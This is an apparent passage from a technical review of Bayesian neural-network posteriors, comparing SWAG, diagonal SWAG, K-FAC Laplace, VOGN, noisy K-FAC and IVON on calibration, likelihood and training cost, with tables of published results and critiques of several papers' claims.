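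Every ImageNet result has a listed variation of zero, presumably because each comes from a single run. The NLL differences between the two posteriors are large for a test set of 50,000 images, but another training run might have produced a different gap. The accuracy difference of 0.12 points on ResNet-152 is too small to interpret.

### Why independent noise had so little effect

Maddox and colleagues computed the main directions of SWAG's covariance for PreResNet-164, a residual network with 164 layers, on CIFAR-100. SWAG-Diag had almost no variance along them, which follows from the number of weights. Suppose SGD moves ResNet-152 only along 20 directions, equally far along each, and all the weights vary by similar amounts. A diagonal covariance has the same total variance but spreads it over 60 million directions, so its variance along each of the original 20 is about three million times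 too small.

Whether this matters for predictions depends on which directions SGD explores. Maddox and colleagues, citing others' work on curvature, suggest that SGD moves mostly in directions where predictions change quickly. Noise along these directions makes the sampled networks disagree, and averaging their predictions lowers the confidence. Independent noise of the same total size mostly moves the weights in directions that hardly affect the output.

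In the two-weight example, deleting the covariances had the opposite effect, making predictions on familiar inputs much too uncertain. The weights in that example varied together along a direction that barely affected those predictions, as one expects of a posterior. If SGD's iterates vary mainly along directions that do affect predictions on familiar inputs, their distribution differs from the posterior in an important way.

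SWAG-Diag lacks SWAG's correlations, and it also has twice as much independent variance, because SWAG halves that part of the covariance. Adjusting the width of each covariance separately on validation data would have made the comparison cleaner.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

On the smaller CIFAR images, Maddox and colleagues trained each network for 300 epochs and took a snapshot after every epoch from epoch 161 onwards. The variances come from all 140 snapshots and the covariances from the last 20. WideResNet is a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width. The first table gives the test NLL, averaged over three runs.

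| Data and network | SGD | SWA | SWA, temperature scaling | SWAG-Diag | SWAG | K-FAC Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.329 | 0.262 | 0.248 | 0.220 | 0.202 | 0.225 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 0.181 | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.147 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.121 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 1.731 | 1.278 | 1.039 | 1.016 | 0.948 | 1.192 |
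| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 0.947 | 0.737 | 0.677 | 0.684 | 0.660 | 0.788 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.796 | 0.668 | 0.613 | 0.615 | 0.608 | 0.769 |

The second gives the ECE for the same networks:

| Data and network | SWA | SWAG-Diag | SWAG | K-FAC Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
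| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.151 | 0.082 | 0.040 | 0.078 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 0.070 | 0.024 | 0.059 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.068 | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.038 |

SWAG had a lower NLL than SWAG-Diag in five of the six cases, but the difference clearly exceeded the variation between runs only for VGG-16 on both data sets and WideResNet on CIFAR-100. For WideResNet on CIFAR-10, SWAG-Diag had the lower NLL by 0.0045, about five times the standard deviation between runs. The two methods' accuracies never differed by more than 0.3 points.

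SWAG's advantage generally grows with the calibration error of the SWA network. It is largest for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, where SWA had an ECE of 0.151, and becomes a disadvantage for WideResNet on CIFAR-10, where SWA's ECE was already within 0.01 of zero. This is consistent with correlated noise acting largely by adding more uncertainty, which helps an overconfident network but harms one that needs little correction.

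SWAG may have added too much noise to PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, where it had a lower NLL than SWAG-Diag but more than twice the calibration error. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020), which reused the original settings, lists a learning rate of 0.05 for this case and 0.01 for VGG-16 and WideResNet. A higher learning rate scatters the snapshots more widely and so produces a wider posterior. This probably made SWAG underconfident, while the weaker noise of SWAG-Diag kept it closer to good calibration.

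The K-FAC Laplace approximation also keeps correlations, and it had a worse NLL than SWAG-Diag in all six cases, but this is weak evidence against Kronecker factors. The accuracy of K-FAC Laplace was close to that of ordinary SGD, which suggests that Maddox and colleagues centred it on the final SGD weights rather than the averaged weights. In four of the six cases, the averaged network with no posterior also had a better NLL than K-FAC Laplace. SGD is the fairer comparison, and K-FAC Laplace improved on its NLL in all six. K-FAC Laplace was also better calibrated than SWAG in three cases, though it had the advantage that Maddox and colleagues tuned its width on validation data for every network. They predicted with sampled weights, before Immer and colleagues showed how much better K-FAC does with linearised prediction.

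### Transfer to STL-10

The gap between the two covariances was larger on unfamiliar data. Maddox and colleagues took the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL-10, which has nearly the same classes but photographs from a different source.

| Method | VGG-16: NLL | ECE | PreResNet-164: NLL | ECE | WideResNet: NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWA | 1.399 | 0.208 | 1.355 | 0.174 | 1.005 | 0.141 |
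| SWA, temperature scaling | 1.408 | 0.209 | 1.223 | 0.165 | 0.971 | 0.137 |
| SWAG-Diag | 1.226 | 0.172 | 1.070 | 0.131 | 0.934 | 0.124 |
| SWAG | 1.140 | 0.146 | 0.971 | 0.111 | 0.871 | 0.102 |

On STL-10, SWAG's NLL was 0.06 to 0.10 lower than SWAG-Diag's, compared with at most 0.02 lower on CIFAR-10. With WideResNet, SWAG did slightly worse than SWAG-Diag on CIFAR-10 but better on STL-10, where its extra noise improved predictions instead of harming them.

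Temperature scaling worked poorly because a temperature tuned on CIFAR-10 images was too low for STL-10. Posterior noise has an advantage here because its effect on the output can vary with the input. With WideResNet on CIFAR-10, SWAG and temperature scaling both had calibration errors below 0.01, so their average confidence could have differed by at most about two percentage points. On STL-10, their calibration errors differed by 3.5 percentage points at nearly equal accuracy. SWAG must therefore have reduced its confidence more on the unfamiliar images, which a single temperature cannot do.

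All the methods were still badly overconfident, with errors of 0.10 or more. The scores also include STL-10's monkey images, a class that CIFAR-10 lacks. The networks will misclassify these images, so any method that lowers confidence improves NLL on them, whether or not it identifies them as unfamiliar. Only the VGG-16 results include a standard deviation across runs, and the gap between SWAG and SWAG-Diag there was about twice that.

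In one test, SWAG was much better than SWAG-Diag at detecting images from unfamiliar classes, but only slightly better than ordinary training. Maddox and colleagues trained a WideResNet on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and compared the entropy of its predictions on those classes with the entropy on the other five. The divergence between the two distributions, where higher is better, was 3.31 for SWAG, 3.14 for plain SGD, 2.27 for SWAG-Diag and 1.68 for SWA. Averaging the weights had made unfamiliar images harder to detect, and SWAG's correlated noise roughly offset that loss.

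### Does SWAG approximate the posterior?

The case for treating SGD's path as a sample from the posterior rests on a 2017 analysis by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei. Suppose the average loss is quadratic with curvature $H$, and the gradients of single examples scatter around their mean with covariance $C$. With a small learning rate $\eta$ and mini-batches of $B$ examples, the weights settle into a Gaussian whose covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

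$$H\Sigma + \Sigma H = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C.$$

If the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction, so that $C = cI$, the solution is $\Sigma = \frac{\eta c}{2B}H^{-1}$. Without a prior, the posterior's covariance for $N$ training examples is $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}$. The two covariances are proportional, and they are equal when $\eta = 2B/(Nc)$. Maddox and colleagues confirmed this on a quadratic loss with two variables.

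The result depends heavily on the noise. Near the optimum of a model that fits its data well, gradient noise tends to be strongest in the directions of highest curvature. If $C$ is proportional to $H$, the same equation gives equal variance in every direction, so the posterior's shape can't be recovered from the path. In the two-weight example, the posterior variance of the sum is 19 times that of the difference, but SGD would give both the same variance.

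The width of SWAG's posterior is a separate problem, because the equation for $\Sigma$ does not include the number of training examples. Doubling the data should halve the posterior's variance, but SWAG's variance stays the same unless someone lowers the learning rate, so the learning rate in effect sets how uncertain the network is. Maddox and colleagues suggest choosing it on validation data, which weakens one of SWAG's advertised advantages over temperature scaling, that it needs no validation set. In their main experiments, they took the learning rates from earlier work on weight averaging.

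They also tested the theory's assumptions on real networks, and several failed:

- The theory needs a loss that curves upwards in every direction. For a trained PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the curvature matrix had eigenvalues from −272 to 3,580.
- The gradient noise has to have full rank, but its total variance was much smaller than the theory would need in so many dimensions, which probably means that many directions had none.
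- The learning rate at which SGD should match the posterior came out between about 1 and 4. Practical rates are 0.1 or 0.01, so the prediction was at least ten times too large.

One requirement partly held, since the total gradient noise stayed nearly constant late in training. But taken at face value, the third result means that the variance of SWAG's posterior is at least ten times too small. This does not show in the predictions. When Maddox and colleagues multiplied the summed covariance by different constants on a WideResNet, 0.25 and 0.5 gave the best NLL, and widening the posterior made the predictions worse.

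Maddox and colleagues' supporting evidence comes from plots of the loss along SWAG's main directions, starting from the averaged weights. The loss rose slowly where SWAG had a large variance and quickly where it had a small one, so SWAG captured the shape of the posterior well within the region that SGD explored. That region has very few dimensions, and Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in a random direction.

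Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that an approximate posterior can be useful without being accurate, because only the averaged prediction matters. In their view, a good average needs networks that fit the data and disagree with each other, wherever they lie in the posterior. SWAG may well supply such networks, but if that is why it works, its success is only weak evidence that its covariance matches the true correlations between weights.

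### Comparisons with ensembles

If disagreement between good networks matters most, the natural alternative to SWAG is an ensemble of separately trained networks. On CIFAR-100 with PreResNet-164, Maddox and colleagues measured an NLL of 0.692 for an ensemble of three ordinary networks and 0.648 for five. A single SWAG run reached 0.660 and took about a fifth as long to train as the five-network ensemble. Three SWAG runs combined reached 0.618.

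They also averaged the predictions of the SGD snapshots without fitting a Gaussian. The snapshots did better than SWAG with VGG-16 (0.188 against 0.202 on CIFAR-10) but clearly worse with the two residual networks. The Gaussian therefore does more than summarize the snapshots, though it does not always improve on them.

Ashukha and colleagues compared the methods more systematically. They object to ranking methods by raw NLL, because a badly chosen temperature can put the methods in almost any order. To avoid this, they split the test set in half, tuned each method's temperature on one half and scored the method on the other. They then computed how many separately trained networks it takes to match each method's score. The table gives this number for 100 weight samples from each posterior.

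| Data and network | Mean-field VI | K-FAC Laplace | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

SWAG scored well above the other two Gaussian approximations. Its lowest score on CIFAR-10 was 2.0, with PreResNet-110. Even at its best, it needed 100 forward passes to match about six independent networks, which need one pass each. The diagonal variational posterior also beat the Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation in all four cases, so methods with a richer covariance did not always rank higher.

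Ashukha and colleagues suggest that SWAG did best because its snapshots describe the local shape of the loss better than the other methods do. Weight averaging is at least as plausible a reason. Of the three methods, only SWAG used an averaged mean, and the study did not test an averaged network on its own. With WideResNet on CIFAR-100, a single ordinary network had an NLL of 0.797 after temperature scaling, and SWAG had 0.614. In the 2019 experiments, the averaged network with temperature scaling reached 0.613 on the same task. The two studies used different training schedules, but the averaged mean could account for nearly all of SWAG's lead on this task.

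Random crops and flips of the test image are another way to get varied predictions with little computation. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, averaging one ordinary network's predictions over ten such crops and flips gave an NLL of 0.174, compared with 0.171 for ten SWAG samples. With PreResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, SWAG was clearly better, at 0.745 against 0.786.

Wilson and Izmailov combined SWAG with ensembles in *MultiSWAG*, which trains several networks from different random starts, fits a SWAG Gaussian to each, and averages predictions over samples from all of them. Training takes as long as for an ordinary ensemble of the same size, but prediction takes 20 times as long because they draw 20 samples from each Gaussian.

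They tested MultiSWAG with a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 images corrupted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. MultiSWAG had a much lower NLL than an ordinary ensemble on heavily corrupted images. With mild corruption, it helped mainly when the ensemble had few networks. *MultiSWA*, an ensemble of the averaged networks without any noise, also beat the ordinary ensemble and was no slower at prediction. Part of the improvement therefore came from weight averaging, although MultiSWAG was better still on the most heavily corrupted images.

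In a second experiment, Wilson and Izmailov varied the width of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. With ordinary training, the test error fell, rose and fell again as the network grew, a pattern known as *double descent*. The pattern was especially strong when they shuffled a fifth of the labels. A single SWAG posterior, which samples around one solution, reduced the rise, and MultiSWAG, which samples around several, removed it. They did not test a diagonal version of MultiSWAG, so it is unclear whether removing the rise requires correlations between weights.

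### Later tests of SWAG and SWAG-Diag

Researchers have since applied SWAG to air-quality monitoring, earthquake-fault detection and the adapters used to fine-tune language models. Maddox and colleagues had already tested it on recurrent language models, where it performed slightly better than the averaged network, but they did not compare it with SWAG-Diag.

An early independent test was less favourable to SWAG than the original 2019 paper. *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2019) used the same three architectures and describes SWAG in its diagonal form. SWAG was better calibrated than the ordinary network in eight of nine cases across three image data sets. The exception was PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-10, where SWAG raised the ECE from 0.031 to 0.049. In the original paper, diagonal SWAG had lowered the ECE in that case from 0.026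 to 0.008.

The clearest later comparison of ranks uses a very different kind of model. *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis* (Nasution, Elliot and Allmendinger, 2026) fitted SWAG to a small network that generates artificial census and survey records. Such records should be useful for statistics without disclosing anything about real people. The table gives the average percentage change in usefulness and in disclosure risk relative to the same generator without SWAG, with one pair of columns for each of two training losses.

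| Covariance | Usefulness, standard loss | Risk, standard loss | Usefulness, Wasserstein loss | Risk, Wasserstein loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | +4.2 | +1.3 | +3.2 | +0.8 |
| Rank 30 | +4.9 | −4.1 | +3.6 | −4.9 |
| Rank 100 | +5.9 | −1.6 | +4.7 | −2.2 |
| Rank 150 | +5.9 | −0.4 | +6.0 | −1.0 |

Every low-rank version was more useful and less risky than the diagonal. This was also true when Nasution and colleagues chose the settings for usefulness alone, although all versions then increased the risk. The averages cover seven data sets but have no error bars, and the generator has only two hidden layers of 256 units. Nasution and colleagues put SWAG's memory at three times the number of generator weights, but this leaves out most of the low-rank part, since the method has to store 152 vectors at rank 150.

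The noise also has a different use in a generator than in a classifier, where the purpose of sampling is to average the predictions. In the generator, each batch of records came from a newly sampled network, so the noise added variety, and averaging over many samples made the records worse.

A diagonal posterior can detect unfamiliar data that SWAG misses. Willow, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing*, trained networks to predict energies and forces in liquid boron nitride and tested whether their uncertainty rose on the solid form. SWAG scored 0.58, barely above a single network's 0.54, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. IVON, the diagonal variational method, scored 1.00, as did an ensemble of ten networks. But IVON's energy predictions for the liquid had about four times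 the error of SWAG's. IVON's posterior may simply have been much wider, which would make solids easier to detect and predictions less accurate.

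## Training speed on ImageNet, structured against diagonal

SWAG and SWAG-Diag train at nearly the same speed because both fit a Gaussian to weights that ordinary SGD has already visited. Variational methods such as noisy K-FAC estimate curvature and sample weights throughout training, so the form of the covariance affects how fast they run. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (Osawa, Swaroop et al., 2019) reports the difference on ImageNet. Noisy K-FAC took 2.4 times as long per epoch as the diagonal method VOGN, but it trained for fewer epochs, so it took 1.6 times as long in total.

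### What the complexity table leaves out

Farquhar and colleagues, who argue that structured covariances may not be worth their extra computation, compare the methods in a table. It gives the growth in time and parameters for a square layer with $K$ inputs and $K$ outputs:

| Posterior | Time for a forward pass | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | $K^2$ | $K^2$ |
| Full covariance | $K^{12}$ | $K^4$ |
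| MVG | $K^3$ | $K^2$ |
| MVG with $P$ pseudo-data pairs | $K^2 + P^3$ | $K^2$ |
| Noisy K-FAC | $K^3$ | $K^2$ |

The entry $K^{12}$ is far too high. Factorising the covariance of $K^2$ weights takes time of order $(K^2)^3 = K^6$. The error may have come from cubing the number of entries in the covariance, $K^4$, instead of the number of weights. For $K = 1{,}024$, the correct figure is about $10^{18}$ operations and the printed one is about $10^{36}$. If training adjusts a triangular root of the covariance directly, it needs no factorisation, and drawing a sample takes time of order $K^4$.

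The $K^3$ entries are correct for drawing one weight matrix from an MVG, but the $K^2$ they stand beside is the time to process a single example. Networks train on minibatches, and all $B$ examples in a minibatch can share one sampled matrix. The layer's own forward pass then takes $BK^2$ multiplications, so the relative overhead of sampling is

$$\frac{K^3}{BK^2} = \frac{K}{B}.$$

A layer 1,024 units wide has an overhead of 8 with a minibatch of 128, but 0.25 with a minibatch of 4,096. Convolutions reduce the overhead further because they reuse their weights.

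K-FAC also has to estimate and invert its factors. For a layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs that processes $b$ examples at $R$ locations each, *Scalable Thermodynamic Second-order Optimization* (2025) gives the time as $O(bRn^2 + n^3)$. The $n^3$ term is for inversion, and a large minibatch makes it relatively small. The $bRn^2$ term is for estimating the factors, and it grows in proportion to the layer's ordinary computation, so a larger minibatch doesn't reduce its share.

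When many GPUs split a minibatch and each draws its own weights, $B$ counts only the images on one GPU. Osawa and colleagues split minibatches of 4,096 images across 128 GPUs this way, so only 32 images shared a sample. Their network, ResNet-18, has three convolutions with the same shape as the example convolution, each applied at 7 by 7 locations. Sampling the weights of one of them takes 6.0 billion multiplications, while its forward pass over 32 images takes 3.7 billion.

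### VOGN and per-example gradients

*Variational Online Gauss-Newton* (VOGN) trains a diagonal Gaussian with updates that resemble Adam's. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$, $s$ a running estimate of each weight's curvature, and $\tau = \delta/N$ the prior precision divided by the number of training examples. Each step draws weights $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2 = 1/(N(s+\tau))$ and then updates

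$$s \leftarrow (1-\beta)s + \beta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i(w)^2, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu - \rho\,\frac{\frac{1}{B}\sum_i g_i(w) + \tau\mu}{s + \tau},$$

where all operations apply to each weight separately.

VOGN's update for $s$ squares each example's gradient before averaging, whereas Adam averages first and then squares. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −3, VOGN's estimate is 9 and Adam's is 0. For $B$ independent examples whose gradients have an expected value of zero, Adam's estimate is smaller by a factor of about $B$. An optimiser can compensate for this with its learning rate, but posterior variances computed from Adam's estimate would be far too large.

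VOGN needs each example's gradient separately. Osawa and colleagues computed these gradients as SLANG does, from each layer's inputs and output gradients. This repeats the backward pass's weight-gradient computation, which is about a third of the arithmetic in an ordinary training step.

Osawa and colleagues took the remaining training settings from Adam, including its initialisation, momentum and learning-rate schedule. VOGN also worked with batch normalisation, which had made noisy Adam, a similar method, unstable in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. To account for random crops and flips, Osawa and colleagues multiplied $N$ by 5 on ImageNet and by 10 on CIFAR-10, which narrows the posterior.

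### Seconds per epoch and total time

Two methods without weight noise help explain the timings. *Online Gauss-Newton* (OGN) is VOGN with gradients computed at the mean weights, and ordinary K-FAC is the corresponding noise-free version of noisy K-FAC. All runs used Tesla P100 GPUs. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Method | Curvature | Weight noise | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
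|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | None | No | 44.13 | 90 | 66 |
| OGN | Diagonal | No | 63.13 | 90 | 95 |
| VOGN | Diagonal | Yes | 76.04 | 90 | 114 |
| K-FAC | Kronecker | No | 133.69 | 60 | 134 |
| Noisy K-FAC | Kronecker | Yes | 179.27 | 60 | 179 |

Farquhar and colleagues cite this experiment for their statement that efficient structured methods take "over twice as long to train an epoch" as mean-field ones. The ratio is 2.36, so the statement is accurate, but it doesn't account for noisy K-FAC training for fewer epochs. Osawa and colleagues write that noisy K-FAC's total time is "about the same" as VOGN's, but by their own figures it took 57% longer. To match VOGN's 114 minutes, noisy K-FAC would have needed to finish in 38 epochs.

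The number of epochs also depends partly on the learning-rate schedule chosen for each method. The rate dropped after epochs 15, 30 and 45 for the two K-FAC methods and after 30, 60 and 80 for the others. The table shows how long each planned run took, not when each method first reached a given accuracy.

### Curvature takes more time than sampling

Noisy K-FAC's extra 103 seconds per epoch over VOGN have two sources:

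| | Diagonal | Kronecker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating and using curvature | 19.0 s | 89.6 s | 70.6 s |
| Adding weight noise | 12.9 s | 45.6 s | 32.7 s |

About two-thirds of the gap thus comes from curvature. Even if sampling took no time for either method, K-FAC would still take 2.1 times as long per epoch as OGN. The $K^3$ that Farquhar and colleagues' table lists for a forward pass accounts for only the smaller part of the gap.

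K-FAC's measured curvature overhead was 2.0 times an SGD epoch, close to what the arithmetic predicts. For a 3 by 3 convolution with equal numbers of input and output channels, computing the input factor takes as much arithmetic as nine forward passes. That is three times the arithmetic of an ordinary training step, or 1.5 times if the computation exploits the factor's symmetry. The similarity between the predicted and measured figures suggests that most of the overhead came from estimating the factors. A larger minibatch would not have reduced it much, but updating the factors less often would have.

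Sampling took much longer than expected from the number of multiplications. Drawing all of ResNet-18's weights from an MVG takes about 23 billion multiplications, or 13% of a training step on 32 images, yet sampling added as much time as a whole SGD epoch. Some of the extra time probably went to computing matrix roots and communicating between GPUs. Every GPU needs the factors to draw its own weights, and ResNet-18's factors have about 95 million entries, compared with 11.7 million for a diagonal covariance.

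VOGN's sampling was also slow, taking about 41 milliseconds per step to draw 11.7 million random numbers. Validation accounts for little of this time, because dropout also averaged ten weight samples on the validation images and took under two seconds more per epoch than SGD. Better code could probably reduce the sampling time of both methods.

### Accuracy and calibration of the same runs

| Method | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | NLL | ECE |
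|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 82.63% | 67.79% | 1.38 | 0.067 |
| OGN | 85.33% | 65.76% | 1.60 | 0.128 |
| VOGN | 73.87% | 67.38% | 1.37 | 0.029 |
| K-FAC | 83.73% | 66.58% | 1.49 | 0.158 |
| Noisy K-FAC | 72.28% | 66.44% | 1.44 | 0.080 |

The extra time did not improve the predictions. Noisy K-FAC was worse than VOGN on all three validation measures and had a worse NLL and ECE than plain SGD. Weight noise helped the diagonal method more, lowering NLL by 0.23 from OGN to VOGN but by only 0.05 from K-FAC to noisy K-FAC.

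This is weak evidence against modelling correlations because Osawa and colleagues spent much less effort on noisy K-FAC than on VOGN. They left noisy K-FAC out of all their other comparisons because they found it difficult and time-consuming to tune. They tried several prior variances, but the reported run used the same prior precision, damping and initial learning rate as VOGN. They also give no standard deviations for noisy K-FAC, while VOGN's accuracy varied by about 0.26 points over three runs.

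The same settings do not give the two methods comparable noise. VOGN adds the prior and damping terms, about 0.00012 in total, directly to each weight's curvature, whereas noisy K-FAC splits them between its two factors. This split can shrink the variance severely, as in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. If the two factors have equal average eigenvalues, the variance in a direction where one factor has eigenvalue 1 and the other 0 is about 90 times smaller than with direct addition. A fair comparison would have tuned the damping separately for each method.

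VOGN, a diagonal method, converged in fewer epochs and reached a better solution when Osawa and colleagues drew two weight samples per GPU instead of one, but each epoch took about 1.5 times as long. At that rate, 90 epochs would take roughly 171 minutes, slightly less than noisy K-FAC's 179.

### Two diagonal methods can differ as much

Bayes by Backprop and VOGN both fit a mean-field Gaussian, but they train it differently. Osawa and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 with the small LeNet-5 network:

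| Method | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 6.96 | 210 | 24 | 67.67% | 0.937 |
| VOGN | 18.33 | 210 | 64 | 67.32% | 0.938 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 11.43 | 800 | 152 | 64.61% | 1.018 |

Bayes by Backprop took 2.4 times as long in total as VOGN, a larger gap than the one between VOGN and noisy K-FAC on ImageNet. Its predictions were also worse, and Osawa and colleagues could not train any of their larger networks with it. A structured method that is faster than Bayes by Backprop may therefore be faster because it uses a better optimiser.

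The times per epoch are not directly comparable. VOGN ran on four GPUs with six weight samples on each, while Bayes by Backprop ran as a single process with one sample for the convolutional layers. VOGN used 257 GPU-minutes and Bayes by Backprop used 152. The number of epochs is the more reliable sign of VOGN's faster convergence. VOGN also took fewer epochs on a sequence of MNIST tasks, training for 100 per task, while a method based on Bayes by Backprop needed 800.

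### IVON removes most of the diagonal overhead

VOGN's per-example gradients turned out to be avoidable. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, presented *Improved Variational Online Newton* (IVON), which estimates curvature from the weight noise and the average gradient $\hat g$:

$$\hat s = \hat g(w)\,\frac{w - \mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the loss for a single weight is $\tfrac{1}{2}cw^2$, so that its curvature is $c$. At $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ the gradient is $c(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon)$, and the formula gives $c\mu\varepsilon/\sigma + c\varepsilon^2$. Averaged over the noise, the first term vanishes and the second is $c$. The estimate takes a few operations per weight, but it is very noisy and often negative. IVON therefore averages it over a long period, typically around 100,000 steps, with an extra term in the update:

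$$s \leftarrow (1-\beta)s + \beta\hat s + \frac{\beta^2(s-\hat s)^2}{2(s+\tau)}.$$

Adding $\tau$ to both sides and completing the square shows what the extra term does:

$$s_{\text{new}} + \tau = \frac{(s+\tau)^2 + \big(s + \tau + \beta(\hat s - s)\big)^2}{2(s+\tau)} \;\geq\; \frac{s+\tau}{2}.$$

However negative $\hat s$ is, a weight's precision can at most halve in one step, so its variance always stays positive.

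Shen and colleagues compared three curvature estimates for ResNet-20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10. Squaring the average gradient gave a negative log-likelihood of 0.464, VOGN's squared per-example gradients gave 0.226, and IVON's estimate gave 0.219. VOGN's estimate needed 645 megabytes of memory, and the other two needed 363 megabytes each.

They also measured training time and peak memory against AdamW:

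| Network | Time, AdamW | Time, VOGN | Time, IVON | Memory, AdamW | Memory, IVON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.38 h | 0.68 h | 0.38 h | 1.7 GB | 1.7 GB |
| GPT-2, 125 million weights | 15.0 h | – | 18.5 h | 21.8 GB | 23.2 GB |
| GPT-2, 355 million weights | 37.5 h | – | 44.7 h | 23.7 GB | 27.7 GB |

IVON is as fast as AdamW on the small network but takes 19% to 23% longer on GPT-2, so describing their run times as "nearly identical" or "almost the same" understates the difference for language models. Shen and colleagues suggest that the sampling step and unoptimised code cause the slowdown. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) reports an overhead of about 1%.

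On ImageNet with ResNet-50, IVON also predicted better than the standard optimisers:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.16% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.63% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.30% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| IVON, 64 samples | 77.46% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

Predicting with the mean weights alone, which takes a single forward pass, gave two-thirds of the NLL gain over SGD. Much of the benefit therefore comes from training with noise, while averaging over samples mainly improves calibration.

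IVON beat SWAG, which models correlations between weights, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20. Its NLL was 0.219 against 0.230, and its ECE was 0.008 against 0.024. The two methods train differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the covariance structure, but it shows that a well-trained diagonal posterior can outperform a structured one.

The speed comes with more settings to tune. On ResNet-20, accuracy ranged from 9.9%, no better than guessing, to 92.7% depending on the initial value of $s$. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random starts on a network of only 83 weights, even after an exhaustive search for good settings. However, the best settings from that search averaged the curvature over about 10,000 steps, a value that Shen and colleagues warn can be unstable. *DMA* also describes IVON as averaging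 squared gradients, which IVON does not do, so the test may not have used the standard algorithm.

Three newer works build on IVON and keep its diagonal covariance. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) adds a correction that reduces gradient noise, and the resulting method, IVON-PoCo, learned more from the same number of training examples. *DP-IVON-Gradsq* (2026) adapts IVON to differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* uses the width of the posterior to control how widely a language model explores during reinforcement learning.

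### Newer timings of Kronecker-factored methods

K-FAC has become faster relative to SGD since 2019, at least as an optimiser. *Inverse-Free Fast Natural Gradient Descent Method for Deep Learning* (2024) presents a method that takes 1.04 times as long per epoch as SGD on average and runs up to 2.07 times faster than K-FAC. This suggests that ordinary K-FAC took up to about twice as long as SGD, compared with three times in Osawa and colleagues' experiment. K-FAC needed a third fewer epochs than SGD on ResNet-32 (75 against 112), the same proportion as on ImageNet (60 against 90).

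Updating the factors infrequently can remove almost all of the curvature overhead. *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (2026) rescales gradients with a learned matrix that has K-FAC's structure, and updates the matrix a fixed number of times per epoch. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, an epoch took 1.027 times as long as with SGD, and accuracy rose from 77.42% to 77.98%. A version with corrected eigenvalues took 1.032 times as long as SGD on ImageNet, and 1.16 times as long as AdamW on a small translation model, where epochs are shorter.

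None of these methods samples weights, so their timings cover only the curvature computation for a structured posterior. Comparing times across papers is also risky. *Temperon* (2026), a paper on another optimiser, reports that the same method took from 14.3 to 21.9 seconds per epoch on one workstation, depending only on when the job ran. The slowest time was 53% longer than the fastest, a difference nearly as large as the gap in total time between noisy K-FAC and VOGN.

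The 2019 figures give a rough estimate of how fast a modern noisy K-FAC could train. If its curvature computation added only 3% to an SGD epoch and its sampling still took 46 seconds, an epoch would take about 91 seconds and 60 epochs would take 91 minutes, compared with VOGN's 114 minutes. But IVON, with an overhead of zero to 23% over Adam, would finish 90 epochs on the same hardware in 67 to 82 minutes. To match IVON, a Kronecker-factored posterior would need faster sampling as well as faster curvature computation.

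## Whether depth makes weight correlations unnecessary

VOGN and IVON make good predictions with large networks even though their covariance is diagonal. Farquhar and colleagues offer a possible reason. A network's predictions can have a rich distribution because the weights have a complicated joint distribution, or because many layers turn simple weights into outputs in a complicated way. Extra layers might then replace covariances, and they are easier to implement. Farquhar and colleagues state this as two hypotheses:

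- *Weight Distribution Hypothesis.* For any network with a full covariance over its weights, there is a deeper network with independent weights that gives a similar distribution over predictions.
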